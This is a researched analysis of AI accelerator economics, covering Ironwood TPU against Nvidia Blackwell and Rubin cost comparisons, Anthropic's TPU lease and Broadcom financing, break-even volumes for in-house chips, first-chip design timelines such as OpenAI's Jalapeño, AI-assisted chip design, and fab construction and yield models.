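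saving = 1 − (19% ÷ utilization)

The forecast was that Anthropic could reach 40 percent, which gives a saving of 52 percent. At 30 percent, the same as Nvidia's, the saving is 37 percent, and at 15 percent the TPU costs more. The 52 percent saving depends on Anthropic's engineers being unusually good at programming TPUs, which is plausible because some of them came from Google.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), published in September 2026, reported what it called the first third-party inference results for Ironwood. The tests ran Qwen3.5 397B, a model anyone can download, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) All chips used an 8-bit number format called FP8. The same chips read the prompts and wrote the answers, an arrangement called aggregated serving, and they produced one token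 at a time. The Nvidia chips tested were the B200 and B300, which are also used in the GB200 and GB300 systems that link 72 GPUs in one rack.

| Operating point | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| 20-second median response | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

*Cost per million tokens, input and output together, from Ibarra and colleagues. The TPU costs are for an outside buyer.*

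Ironwood had its largest advantage when the chips handled many requests at once and each user received only 20 tokens a second. Under those conditions, it delivered 50 percent more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96 percent more than the B300. Nearly all of its advantage over the B200 comes from its lower price. Ironwood processed only 5 percent more tokens a second per chip (9,364 compared with 8,903), so the B200 must have cost about 43 percent more per hour (1.05 × 1.43 = 1.50). Ironwood users also waited longer for the first token, 5.4 seconds on average compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

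These figures use external TCO, the cost to a customer, which includes the vendor's margin. Internal TCO is the cost to the company that designed the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Ironwood's internal TCO at $1.03 per chip-hour, which raises its advantage over the B200 from 50 to 77 percent. The two percentages imply an external TCO of about $1.21. A developer deciding whether to buy TPUs should use the external figure, while one deciding whether to design a chip should use the internal figure only if it expects to match Google's costs.

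Other conditions favored Nvidia. The B200 was cheaper when the median response took about 30 seconds. Nvidia's chips also lead when they use 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot process natively, though this sacrifices some quality. In production, large operators often use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing responses, and Google's software for outside customers did not yet do this well. Ironwood, using the same chips for both tasks, was about 30 percent worse per dollar than a GB300 rack that split them at mid-range response times, even at Google's internal cost. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to close the gap within months.

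### Nvidia's case

Ironwood now has to compete with Vera Rubin, but SemiAnalysis had not tested the two against each other by September. CoreWeave, a cloud company in which Nvidia has invested, reported that Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200. In July, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) pointed out in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that CoreWeave had used GB200 results from 2025, and that software had improved a lot since then. Compared with GB300 running current software, Rubin's lead was about two times at up to 100 tokens a second per user and four times at around 200.

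Rubin also costs more to own. Each of its GPUs costs an estimated $3.57 an hour, while a GB300 costs $2.36 and a GB200 only $1.84. After accounting for this, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball calculated that Rubin's tokens were about 1.5 times cheaper than GB200's at up to 100 tokens a second, and three times cheaper from 200 to 250. These ratios rest on CoreWeave's unverified results from a pre-production rack running DeepSeek R1, an older model. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports Nvidia's claim that token costs are up to 35 times lower than GB300's, far above the fivefold best case in SemiAnalysis's comparison.

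The hourly costs allow a rough comparison with the TPU. If Rubin is 1.5 times cheaper than GB200 at ordinary speeds, it does the work of one GB200-hour for about $1.23. An hour of Ironwood costs an outside buyer about $1.21 and Google $1.03. Even on the generous assumption that an Ironwood does as much work as a GB200, it no longer has a price advantage for outside buyers at those speeds, though it still saves Google a little. At 200 tokens a second, Rubin does the same work for about $0.61, well below both Ironwood costs.

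Google also has a newer chip for inference, the TPU 8i, which can process 4-bit numbers. Ibarra and colleagues strongly believe that it will compete with Rubin. But in 2025, SemiAnalysis warned that Rubin systems could become cheaper than Google's eighth-generation TPUs even for Google's own work, according to The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%*. The two views are ten months apart, and neither is a test result.

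The best-known argument for Nvidia is its software. Programmers have spent years writing for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and new open models usually run on Nvidia GPUs the day they are released. Getting one model to run well on Ironwood for the September test took hundreds of hours of engineering. Rubin can also reuse the low-level programs written for Blackwell, although engineers will still want to tune them.

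GPUs are also more flexible. An Ironwood chip multiplies matrices on a grid 256 cells wide and has to fill unused cells with zeros. If a model's attention mechanism works on blocks 128 wide, as in Llama 3 8B, at most half of the grid does useful work during those steps. With blocks 64 wide, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss, the limit is a quarter. A GPU handles both sizes with little loss. Google can choose dimensions that suit its chips when it designs a model, so it loses less performance than a cloud customer who wants to run someone else's model. But a promising new architecture may still fit a developer's own chip badly.

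A GPU is also easier to resell or rent out. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose 40 percent from its low in October 2025, although the chip dates from 2022. Far fewer companies could use a secondhand TPU, and fewer still could use a chip designed around one developer's models. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion in which a special company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support the chips' residual value for the senior lenders. Lenders seldom need such support for equipment they are sure they can resell. If a chip is worth nothing to anyone else after five years, the developer has to recover the chip's whole price by using it.

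### How Anthropic got TPUs without designing them

Anthropic and Google announced their main TPU agreement in October 2025. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) describes the agreement as covering up to one million TPUs and worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) said Anthropic would use the chips to train and serve its Claude models.

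Patel and colleagues estimated that, of the million chips, Anthropic would buy 400,000 Ironwoods directly from Broadcom in finished racks, for about $10 billion, or $25,000 a chip. It would put them in facilities supplied by two former cryptocurrency miners, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, and pay the cloud company Fluidstack to look after them. It would rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for about $42 billion, enough to run them continuously for five years at the estimated price of $1.60 per TPU-hour.

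Google had prepared for this by investing in Anthropic. It accepted non-voting shares and a 15 percent cap on its stake, according to Patel and colleagues.

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of next-generation TPUs starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that a Broadcom securities filing put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the gigawatt due in 2026. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029.

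Anthropic's stock-market prospectus then revealed that the company has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPUs, and that Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion toward the rent, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). Instead of receiving the loan in cash, Anthropic covers that part of the rent by giving Broadcom notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. The contracts set the interest at 9 percent, or 13 percent for notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, so at 9 percent, $1 billion of rent paid this way grows to about $1.31 billion after three years. Anthropic withheld the price of the chips from the filing, so outsiders can't calculate how much it saves.

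The agreement gives Anthropic much of the benefit of an in-house chip. Anthropic gets a cheaper alternative to Nvidia and can tune its software closely to the hardware, without hiring a chip team or risking a failed tape-out. But it depends heavily on Google, a competitor, and on Broadcom, which is now both its supplier and its lender. Anthropic warns that Broadcom's two roles create "potential conflicts of interest". Some kinds of default could make most of the lease payments due at once, and Anthropic could make only limited use of the $42 billion facility to cover them.

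Anthropic has kept other options open, including the purchase reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). It has also written software that assigns work to different chips across its cloud providers, which Forlini notes took "years of significant investment". That investment is the closest thing Anthropic has to a chip designer's fixed cost, but the software, unlike a chip design, remains useful when another company makes a better chip.

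### What a threat to leave is worth

A developer can gain from an alternative without using it. The most a supplier can charge is:

highest price = alternative's cost for the same work + cost of switching

Suppose a developer could do its work on TPUs for $1.60 an hour, and rewriting its software would add $0.40 an hour over the life of the chips. Nvidia can then charge up to $2.00 an hour for the same work. If the developer rewrites the software first, Nvidia has to cut its price to $1.60 to keep the order, and the developer saves $0.40 an hour on the GPUs it continues to buy.

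Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on its whole Nvidia fleet in this way by November 2025, before it had deployed a single TPU. The Decoder described this as a discount that OpenAI won by credibly threatening to switch. But Patel and colleagues also argued that Nvidia prefers investing in AI developers to cutting its prices, since lower prices would hurt its gross margin and alarm its shareholders. If the 30 percent comes from such an investment, OpenAI gives up shares in exchange, unlike with a discount. Say OpenAI buys GPUs for $100 and Nvidia invests $30. If the shares are worth $30, OpenAI has sold them at a fair price and saved nothing. If they are worth $10, it has saved $20. The 30 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on what OpenAI gained.

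Nishball and colleagues offer broader evidence that competing chips restrain Nvidia's prices. A Rubin system costs $38.1 per watt of power capacity and a GB300 system $37.4, although Rubin delivers more than twice the computing performance per watt. They calculate that Nvidia could charge about 40 percent more for Rubin servers and still give buyers cheaper computation than before. They suggest that Nvidia holds back because it fears competition authorities and doesn't want to push customers toward other chips. If the risk of losing customers does influence Nvidia, Google's TPU keeps prices down even for developers that could never use one. These motives are the analysts' guess, however, and Nvidia may just have been slow to see how much customers would pay.

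A developer has less leverage in threatening to leave Nvidia when the alternative chips are sold out. TPUs and Trainium chips need the same scarce wafers and memory as GPUs, and Nishball and colleagues argued in May that Nvidia's better supply forced developers such as Anthropic to buy from it anyway. The threat also depends on someone having built an alternative. OpenAI could use the TPU to bargain with Nvidia only because Google had designed the chip for its own use and then decided to sell it.

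### How many chips pay for a design

A chip design has a fixed cost, which is the same for a thousand chips as for a million. The number of chips needed to recover it is:

break-even volume = F ÷ [h × (r × A − C)]

F is the fixed cost, and h is the number of hours each chip runs. A is the hourly cost of the chip the developer would otherwise use, and C is the hourly cost of its own chip. r is the ratio of the work the developer's chip does to the work the alternative does, so a chip that does 80 percent as much has an r of 0.8.

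Developers do not publish their design costs, so the table assumes $1 billion for engineers, software, masks and one successful tape-out. It also assumes that each chip runs continuously for five years (43,800 hours), the upper end of the useful life that Patel and colleagues give for a GPU cluster. Finally, it assumes that the developer's chip costs $1.03 an hour, the same as Google's Ironwood. A newcomer is unlikely to match that figure, because Google is on its seventh generation and orders in huge volumes.

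| Alternative | Hourly cost | Break-even, equal work | Break-even, 80% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning GB200 | $1.84 | 28,000 chips | 52,000 chips |
| Renting Ironwood (2025 estimate) | $1.60 | 40,000 chips | 91,000 chips |
| Owning Rubin, per GB200-hour of work | $1.23 | 114,000 chips | never |
| Buying Ironwood | $1.21 | 127,000 chips | never |

*Calculated from SemiAnalysis's hourly costs and the assumptions above. The Rubin row applies at up to 100 tokens a second per user.*

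A developer that would otherwise own GB200s saves $0.81 an hour per chip, or about $35,000 over a chip's life. At that rate, the billion-dollar design cost is recovered after 28,000 chips, far fewer than Anthropic's million TPUs. Even if the design cost $5 billion, 141,000 chips would recover it. A fleet of a million would save $35 billion.

The saving shrinks quickly when the developer has better alternatives. If it can buy Ironwoods at $1.21 an hour, its own design saves only $0.18 an hour and needs more than four times the volume. Selling TPUs to outside buyers therefore weakens the case for every other in-house chip.

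At the scale of a frontier developer, the chip's performance matters more than the design cost. A chip that costs $1.03 an hour has to do at least 56 percent of a GB200's work to save anything, however many the developer orders. Against an Ironwood bought from Google, the minimum is 85 percent. Volume can also be a problem if the chip suits only part of the fleet, as with OpenAI's inference-only Jalapeño. Competing chips also improve during the design work. A team that began designing an Ironwood-class chip to replace GB200s could expect to break even at 28,000 chips, but if the chip arrives when rivals have Rubin, it needs 114,000. For services that deliver 200 tokens a second to each user, the in-house chip would lose money at any volume, because Rubin does the same work for $0.61.

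## Designing a first chip: stages, timing and failures

An in-house chip that arrives after Nvidia's next generation may need several times the volume to pay for itself, so a developer needs a realistic estimate of how long its first chip will take. Published figures are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the process. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* treats 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading AI chip. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, allow two to three years to design, fabricate and deploy one. Patel, Cozma and Wong (2023), in *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*, put the time from the start of development to large-scale use at about four years.

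### From workload to working chips

The developer first decides whether the chip will handle training, inference or both, how large the models will be, and how quickly users need answers. Architects then choose the arithmetic units, memory and links between chips, and test these choices by running models on a software simulation of the chip. OpenAI's simulator for Jalapeño predicts the real hardware's speed to within 5 percent, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026).

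Engineers next write the logic in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Meanwhile, other engineers verify the design by looking for cases in which the circuit gives a wrong result. They use simulations and FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips that can imitate the new design. This testing often misses mistakes. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14 percent of chip projects needed no second version.

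Physical design overlaps with verification. Much of the work is timing closure, which means adjusting the layout until every signal arrives within its clock cycle. After tape-out, the foundry needs three or four months to build up the layers of a leading-edge chip, and packaging takes a few more weeks. Engineers then test the samples and correct any faults. Fixing a fault in the transistors means starting again with fresh wafers. If changing the wiring is enough, the foundry can finish wafers it has kept half-made, because it adds the wiring last.

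| Stage | Months from the start | Who sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the workload | 0–3 | Developer |
| Architecture | 2–8 | Developer |
| Logic design and verification | 6–21 | Developer and design partner |
| Physical design and tape-out | 12–22 | Mainly the design partner |
| Fabrication | 22–26 | Foundry |
| Packaging with memory | 26–28 | Foundry and memory maker |
| Testing and correction | 28–36 | Developer, plus the foundry if the chip needs new masks |
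| Software | 8–36 and later | Developer |
| Deployment at scale | 36–48 | Foundry, memory maker and data-center owner |

*Illustrative schedule, fitted to Futurum's range for tape-out and the four years given by Patel and colleagues. The split between stages is approximate.*

On this schedule, the developer and its partner control the first 22 months and most of the eight months of testing. Suppliers largely control the other 18 months. A foundry will rush a small batch of samples for a higher fee, but a large order has to wait for wafers, packaging and HBM, like other customers' orders.

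A developer can still save time at deployment if it designs the whole system. Google could not use a TPU v3 supercomputer until workers had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late component held up the rest. Jouppi and colleagues explain that from TPU v4 on, optical switches let Google use each rack of 64 chips as soon as it was ready.

### Google needed seven generations to draw level

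In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would force it to double its data centers. It started a chip project in response. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, report that the team designed, verified, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, and that Google had used it since 2015. (Patel and colleagues give 2016 for the start of production, which is when Google announced the chip.)

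The first TPU was much simpler than a current AI chip. It only ran inference, used an older manufacturing process and had ordinary memory instead of HBM. It delivered 30 times the performance per watt of the GPUs of its day for inference. TPU v2 followed in 2017 and could also train models.

After this early lead, Google fell behind Nvidia on the speed of individual chips. Patel and colleagues write that TPU v4 and v5 were well below Nvidia's best chips of the time. The 2023 v5p had a peak of 459 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 989 trillion for the 2022 H100. The sixth generation came close to the H100 in computing speed but arrived two years later and had two stacks of HBM to the H100's five. Ironwood, the seventh, almost matched Blackwell in speed and memory bandwidth. It became generally available about a year after Blackwell and 12 years after Google decided to build a TPU.

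Part of the gap was deliberate. Google traded some speed for reliability, and until 2023 its main AI workload was recommendation for search and advertising, which needs less arithmetic per piece of data than a language model does. Patel and colleagues also argue that GPU makers advertise peak speeds their chips can't sustain.

Despite this gap, Google trained every Gemini model on TPUs, making up for weaker chips by linking more of them. From TPU v2 to Ironwood, the peak speed of a single chip rose about 100-fold, while that of a full TPU supercomputer rose 3,600-fold. A developer's early chips can therefore be useful without matching Nvidia's if the developer can build a good system around them and has suitable work for them. Google, for example, could use its early TPUs for search and advertising.

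### What OpenAI's nine months cover

OpenAI and Broadcom announced the Jalapeño chip on June 24, 2026. OpenAI said development took nine months "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out". A bullet point at the top of the announcement describes the nine months as "from design to production", which can't be right because the chip was not in production in June.

Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's labs, give a longer history. Design work began in the middle of 2024, when OpenAI made its first hires for the team, and the tape-out came about 16 months later, in November 2025. This is consistent with OpenAI's figure of nine months if the company starts counting in about February 2025, once it had a team and a plan. Compared with Futurum's 18 to 24 months, OpenAI was at least nine months faster by its own count, but two to eight months faster if the count starts with the first hires.

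Sixteen months is still very quick for a company's first chip, but the people involved were experienced. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, co-wrote the 2017 TPU paper. Broadcom brought packaging methods it had developed over a decade, largely on TPUs.

By late August 2026, OpenAI had been testing real chips for about three months, so the first samples probably arrived in May, six months after tape-out. TSMC was already making a revised version with about 25 percent better performance per watt. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues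 expect most of the volume at the end of 2027.

| Milestone | Date | Months from the start |
|---|---|---|
| First hires | Mid-2024 | 0 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
| First samples (inferred) | About May 2026 | 22 |
| First systems (planned) | End of 2026 | 29 |
| Most of the volume (planned) | End of 2027 | 41 |

*Jalapeño's schedule, from Shan and colleagues and OpenAI.*

More than half of the 41 months come after the tape-out. Nvidia's Rubin had the same kind of tape-out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, yet it brought in $20 billion in the quarter Nvidia reported in November 2026. Most of the difference is probably because Nvidia had reserved enormous supply and had customers waiting.

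OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. Two racks with 128 chips in total draw roughly 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run about 80,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. Anthropic's 2025 TPU agreement covers up to a million chips.

In early tests on three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the tests used single requests instead of the long, many-step sessions typical of AI agents. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's Rubin the fairer comparison and estimate that it and Jalapeño produce about the same number of output tokens per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. Jalapeño did not yet use it, so its costs should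 fall further. OpenAI still needs other companies' chips for training, for which Jalapeño is not designed.

Much less is known about OpenAI's work with Samsung. On September 9, 2026, Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean office, spoke of "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". He gave no details, and Samsung would not confirm anything about a customer, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* takes the remark to mean that Samsung will fabricate some of OpenAI's processors, but notes that OpenAI did not say whether these would include Jalapeño. Kim may also have meant memory, which Samsung probably supplies for Jalapeño already. Moving Jalapeño's fabrication from TSMC to Samsung would require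 OpenAI to repeat the physical design and the tape-out, because the two foundries have different transistors and design rules.

### What Anthropic has confirmed

Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it is building an in-house chip team. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Business Insider the company would design the chip together with its future models. According to a job advertisement, Anthropic also wants Claude to learn verification in simulated environments, especially formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a circuit under all possible conditions.

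Anthropic's talks with Samsung about manufacturing a chip, which The Information reported in July, are known only from anonymous sources. At that point Anthropic had not decided what the chip would do, how powerful it would be or how it would fit into a server, and it could still drop the project (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*). Anthropic declined to comment on Samsung and said that chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia would remain central to its plans. It has hired Clive Chan, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's chip. SiliconANGLE speculates that the chip will probably be for inference.

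Anthropic has announced no dates. Most first chips take longer than Jalapeño, but if the project began in the summer of 2026 and matched Jalapeño's pace, the tape-out would come in late 2027, the first systems around the end of 2028 and large volumes a year later.

### Dojo, Maia and Meta's early chips

In August 2021, Tesla presented D1, the chip for its Dojo supercomputer, which was meant to train driving software on video. Four years later, Elon Musk closed the project and called its second generation "an evolutionary dead end". Tesla was also designing chips for its cars, and Musk had concluded that a future version, AI6, could handle training too, so he saw no sense in dividing the engineers between two designs. About 20 of the engineers had already left for a startup, DensityAI, according to Bloomberg. In January 2026, Musk said Tesla would resume work on Dojo's third generation.

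Microsoft announced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in November 2023. In June 2025, The Information reported that the next one had been delayed by at least six months, into 2026. The report attributed the delay to unplanned design changes, a shortage of staff and high turnover. Some of the changes added features that OpenAI had requested, which made the chip unstable in simulation. Microsoft had the chip, now called Maia 200, running in an Iowa data center by January 2026.

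Reuters reported that Meta gave up on an inference chip in 2022 after it did badly in a small trial, and then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. A later Meta chip has worked well enough to run recommendations on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta and Microsoft both have their own chips in use, but neither has come close to replacing Nvidia. Shan and colleagues write that the two programs never got off the ground, which is too harsh. The programs ran into trouble before volume production, because of changing requirements, lost staff or a chip that performed worse than a GPU, so owning a factory would not have helped. How much such problems slow a developer depends on whether it has ordered enough other chips in the meantime. Meta had to catch up on GPUs after its chip failed, whereas OpenAI is still buying from Nvidia and AMD.

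### Building for models that do not exist yet

On the illustrative schedule, a developer fixes the architecture at month 8, reaches large-scale use at month 48, and then needs several years of service from the chip. Models can change a great deal in that time. The original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared at a conference in December 2017. Fifteen months later, transformers accounted for 21 percent of Google's production AI work. Jouppi and colleagues put them at 74 percent of the work on training TPUs in 2026. Recurrent networks, an older design for handling language, have practically disappeared.

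Such a change has hurt Google too. Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the TPU v4i, which Google designed for inference, could not run PaLM, then Google's best language model. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they fill 540 gigabytes. A v4i has 8 gigabytes of HBM, so holding the parameters alone would take 68 chips.

Yet Jouppi and colleagues report that the basic layout of TPU v2 has lasted through every training TPU since. That layout has large units for multiplying matrices, fast memory and direct links between chips, all of which transformers need. Google mostly made these parts bigger and faster with each generation. A chip with a general layout is therefore fairly safe from a change in model design, but it may still have too little memory.

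Developers reply that nobody knows their future models better than they do. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* describes model researchers asking chip engineers directly for the features they need. OpenAI's experience gives the argument some support. OpenAI began work on Jalapeño in mid-2024, a few months before it released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. OpenAI could already see how much this would increase the number of tokens a chip has to produce, while an outside chip designer could not.

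This advantage fades after a year or two, because a developer's own researchers don't know what they will be building in 2030. OpenAI seems to have allowed for that. Ho told Reuters that Jalapeño should suit all kinds of future language models (Cherney, 2026, *OpenAI unveils custom chip it designed with Broadcom*), but he did not have to rely on a forecast of what they would look like. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño is a general inference chip that copes with awkward matrix sizes. It uses the same hardware to read prompts and write answers, so OpenAI can shift capacity between the two as the balance changes. OpenAI also got three open models running well within two months, none of which were in the chip's original production plan.

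Close contact with researchers can even slow a project down, because they will keep finding reasons to change the chip. Late requests can delay it, as they did with Maia. A developer can instead adapt its next model to the finished chip, but it may then pass over a better model design that runs poorly on that chip.

### What AI can speed up

The longest-running dispute about AI in chip design concerns AlphaChip, Google's software for arranging the large blocks on a chip. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described training it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. AlphaChip placed one block at a time and earned a higher reward for shorter wires and less crowding. The researchers reported layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, produced in under six hours instead of months.

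Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques and a commercial tool generally did as well or better. Google's team replied that the researchers had skipped the pre-training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and tested on outdated manufacturing processes. The pre-training objection is serious, since learning from earlier designs was the paper's main idea. But Google's best evidence comes from confidential TPU designs, so outsiders can't compare AlphaChip with other tools on the same chips. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand. Google has used AlphaChip on several generations of TPU, which is good evidence that it is useful but not that it beats the alternatives. AlphaChip also handles only one part of physical design.

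Jalapeño is a broader test. Futurum reports that Ho said his team ran hundreds of AI agents overnight on verification, timing closure and reducing area. The agents read the logs, looked for the cause of a problem, changed the settings and tried again. According to OpenAI, AI shrank the chip's matrix engine by 10 percent and another arithmetic unit by 8 percent. If those two took up 40 and 10 percent of the die, the whole die would shrink by about 5 percent. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) recounts that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Business Insider that the models had started from components engineers had already optimized and had taken weeks off the schedule.

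The weeks the agents saved are a small part of the difference between nine months and the usual 18 to 24. The agents may have saved more time in verification, but OpenAI has published no breakdown, and there is no similar project without AI for comparison. Futurum, which advises technology companies, doubts that others can do the same without a partner like Broadcom and a frontier developer's own models and tools. OpenAI's second chip is already well into development, and the time it takes will be better evidence.

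The gains are clearest in software, which has long been Nvidia's strongest defense. For some parts of one language model, code written by OpenAI's models ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code written by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. A new chip may therefore become useful much sooner after samples arrive than it would have a few years ago.

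For the project as a whole, the time to large-scale use is:

total time = design time ÷ speedup + time after tape-out

The illustrative schedule allows 22 months for design and 26 for everything else, so AI that doubles the speed of design cuts the total from 48 months to 37. The developer can also settle the architecture closer to the date of use, so it has to guess less about future models. If design took no time, the chip would still need 26 months. AI can shorten some of the eight months of testing in that figure, but not all. A standard reliability test, for example, runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The remaining 18 months depend mostly on how fast TSMC and the memory makers can deliver, which a developer's design tools don't affect.

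## Building and running a chip factory

A developer that wants to control production in the months after tape-out has to own a factory. It needs a site with a cleanroom, machines, a manufacturing process, experienced staff and enough orders to keep the machines busy. A developer with enough money can get land and a building fairly quickly, but the machines have waiting lists, very few companies own a leading-edge process, and not many people have ever started up a factory that uses one.

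### Buildings, machines and know-how

A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so a factory needs constantly filtered air, along with ultrapure water, very reliable power and floors that hardly vibrate. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey measured how long factories built between 1990 and 2020 took to get from the start of construction to production. The average was 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, which VerWey attributes partly to permits.

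Leading-edge chip factories take longer to build than others. TSMC needed about 28 months for the first phase of Fab 18 in Tainan, which opened in 2020, and about 43 months for its first Arizona factory, which began volume production at the end of 2024. TSMC could not find enough people in Arizona who knew how to install the equipment, so it sent technicians from Taiwan.

When TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in Taiwan in 2018, it expected to spend more than NT$500 billion, then about $17 billion, on the first three phases. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce put TSMC's investment in three Arizona factories at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The Arizona factories will use newer processes, so comparing the two figures overstates the cost difference between the countries. Boston Consulting Group and the US industry's trade association estimated in 2020 that building a leading-edge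 factory and running it for ten years costs about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan, and that government subsidies explain much of the gap. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights calculated in 2025 that processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10 percent more in Arizona. Most of the cost of a wafer is for machines, whose price is the same everywhere.

ASML's EUV machines are the hardest to get. The company sold 44 in 2024 for €8.3 billion, or roughly €190 million each. Suppose a process uses EUV light for 20 layers, and a machine prints one layer on an average of 100 wafers an hour, including stops for maintenance. One machine can then handle about 3,650 wafers a month, so a factory processing 40,000 wafers a month needs 11 machines, a quarter of the number ASML sold in 2024. Memory makers want the same machines, and ASML cannot quickly build more because its suppliers,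 such as the mirror maker Zeiss, need years to expand.

A manufacturing process is the recipe for more than a thousand steps of coating, printing, etching and cleaning. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have spent decades developing theirs. A newcomer can license a process but still has to learn to use it. GlobalFoundries, an experienced foundry, licensed Samsung's 14-nanometer process in 2014 and took about two years to reach volume production in a factory it already owned. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, got its 2-nanometer technology from IBM and began building its factory in September 2023. Rapidus received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and had working test transistors seven months later. It planned volume production for 2027, about four years after construction began.

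### Yield and the cost of a working chip

In the simplest model of yield, faults land on a wafer at random and a single fault ruins a die. If a die has area A and there are D faults per square centimeter, it has A × D faults on average, and its chance of having none is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Many AI chips use dies of about 8 square centimeters, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A standard wafer holds about 64 dies this size. About 45 percent of them work if there are 0.1 faults per square centimeter, but only about 4 percent if there are 0.4.

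| Faults per square centimeter | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 43 | $470 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 29 | $700 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 13 | $1,550 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 2.6 | $7,670 |

*Calculated for 8-square-centimeter dies at $20,000 a wafer, the price Epoch AI assumes for TSMC's 3-nanometer process.*

Going from 0.1 to 0.4 faults per square centimeter makes a large working die 11 times as expensive and cuts the factory's output of working dies by the same factor, although the machines and the electricity bill are unchanged. For a small die of 1 square centimeter, the yield drops from 90 to 67 percent and the cost rises by only 35 percent. Foundries therefore like to start a new process with phone chips. Chips for cars and robots are also usually much smaller than data-center chips, so they would suit a new factory better.

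The model underestimates the yield of AI chips because it doesn't account for repair. An AI chip contains many copies of the same processing unit, and the maker can switch off faulty ones. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 such units, and the main version of the chip uses 132. Suppose these units fill 6 of a die's 8 square centimeters and there are enough spares to cover the faulty ones. Only a fault in the other 2 square centimeters then ruins the die, and the yield at 0.4 faults per square centimeter is 45 percent instead of 4. At 0.1 faults it is 82 percent. Faults also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the model predicts.

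Other omissions make the model too optimistic. Some dies have no faults but run too slowly or use too much power, and a mistake in the design can ruin every die on the wafer. Packaging can also fail, which usually wastes expensive memory along with the logic die.

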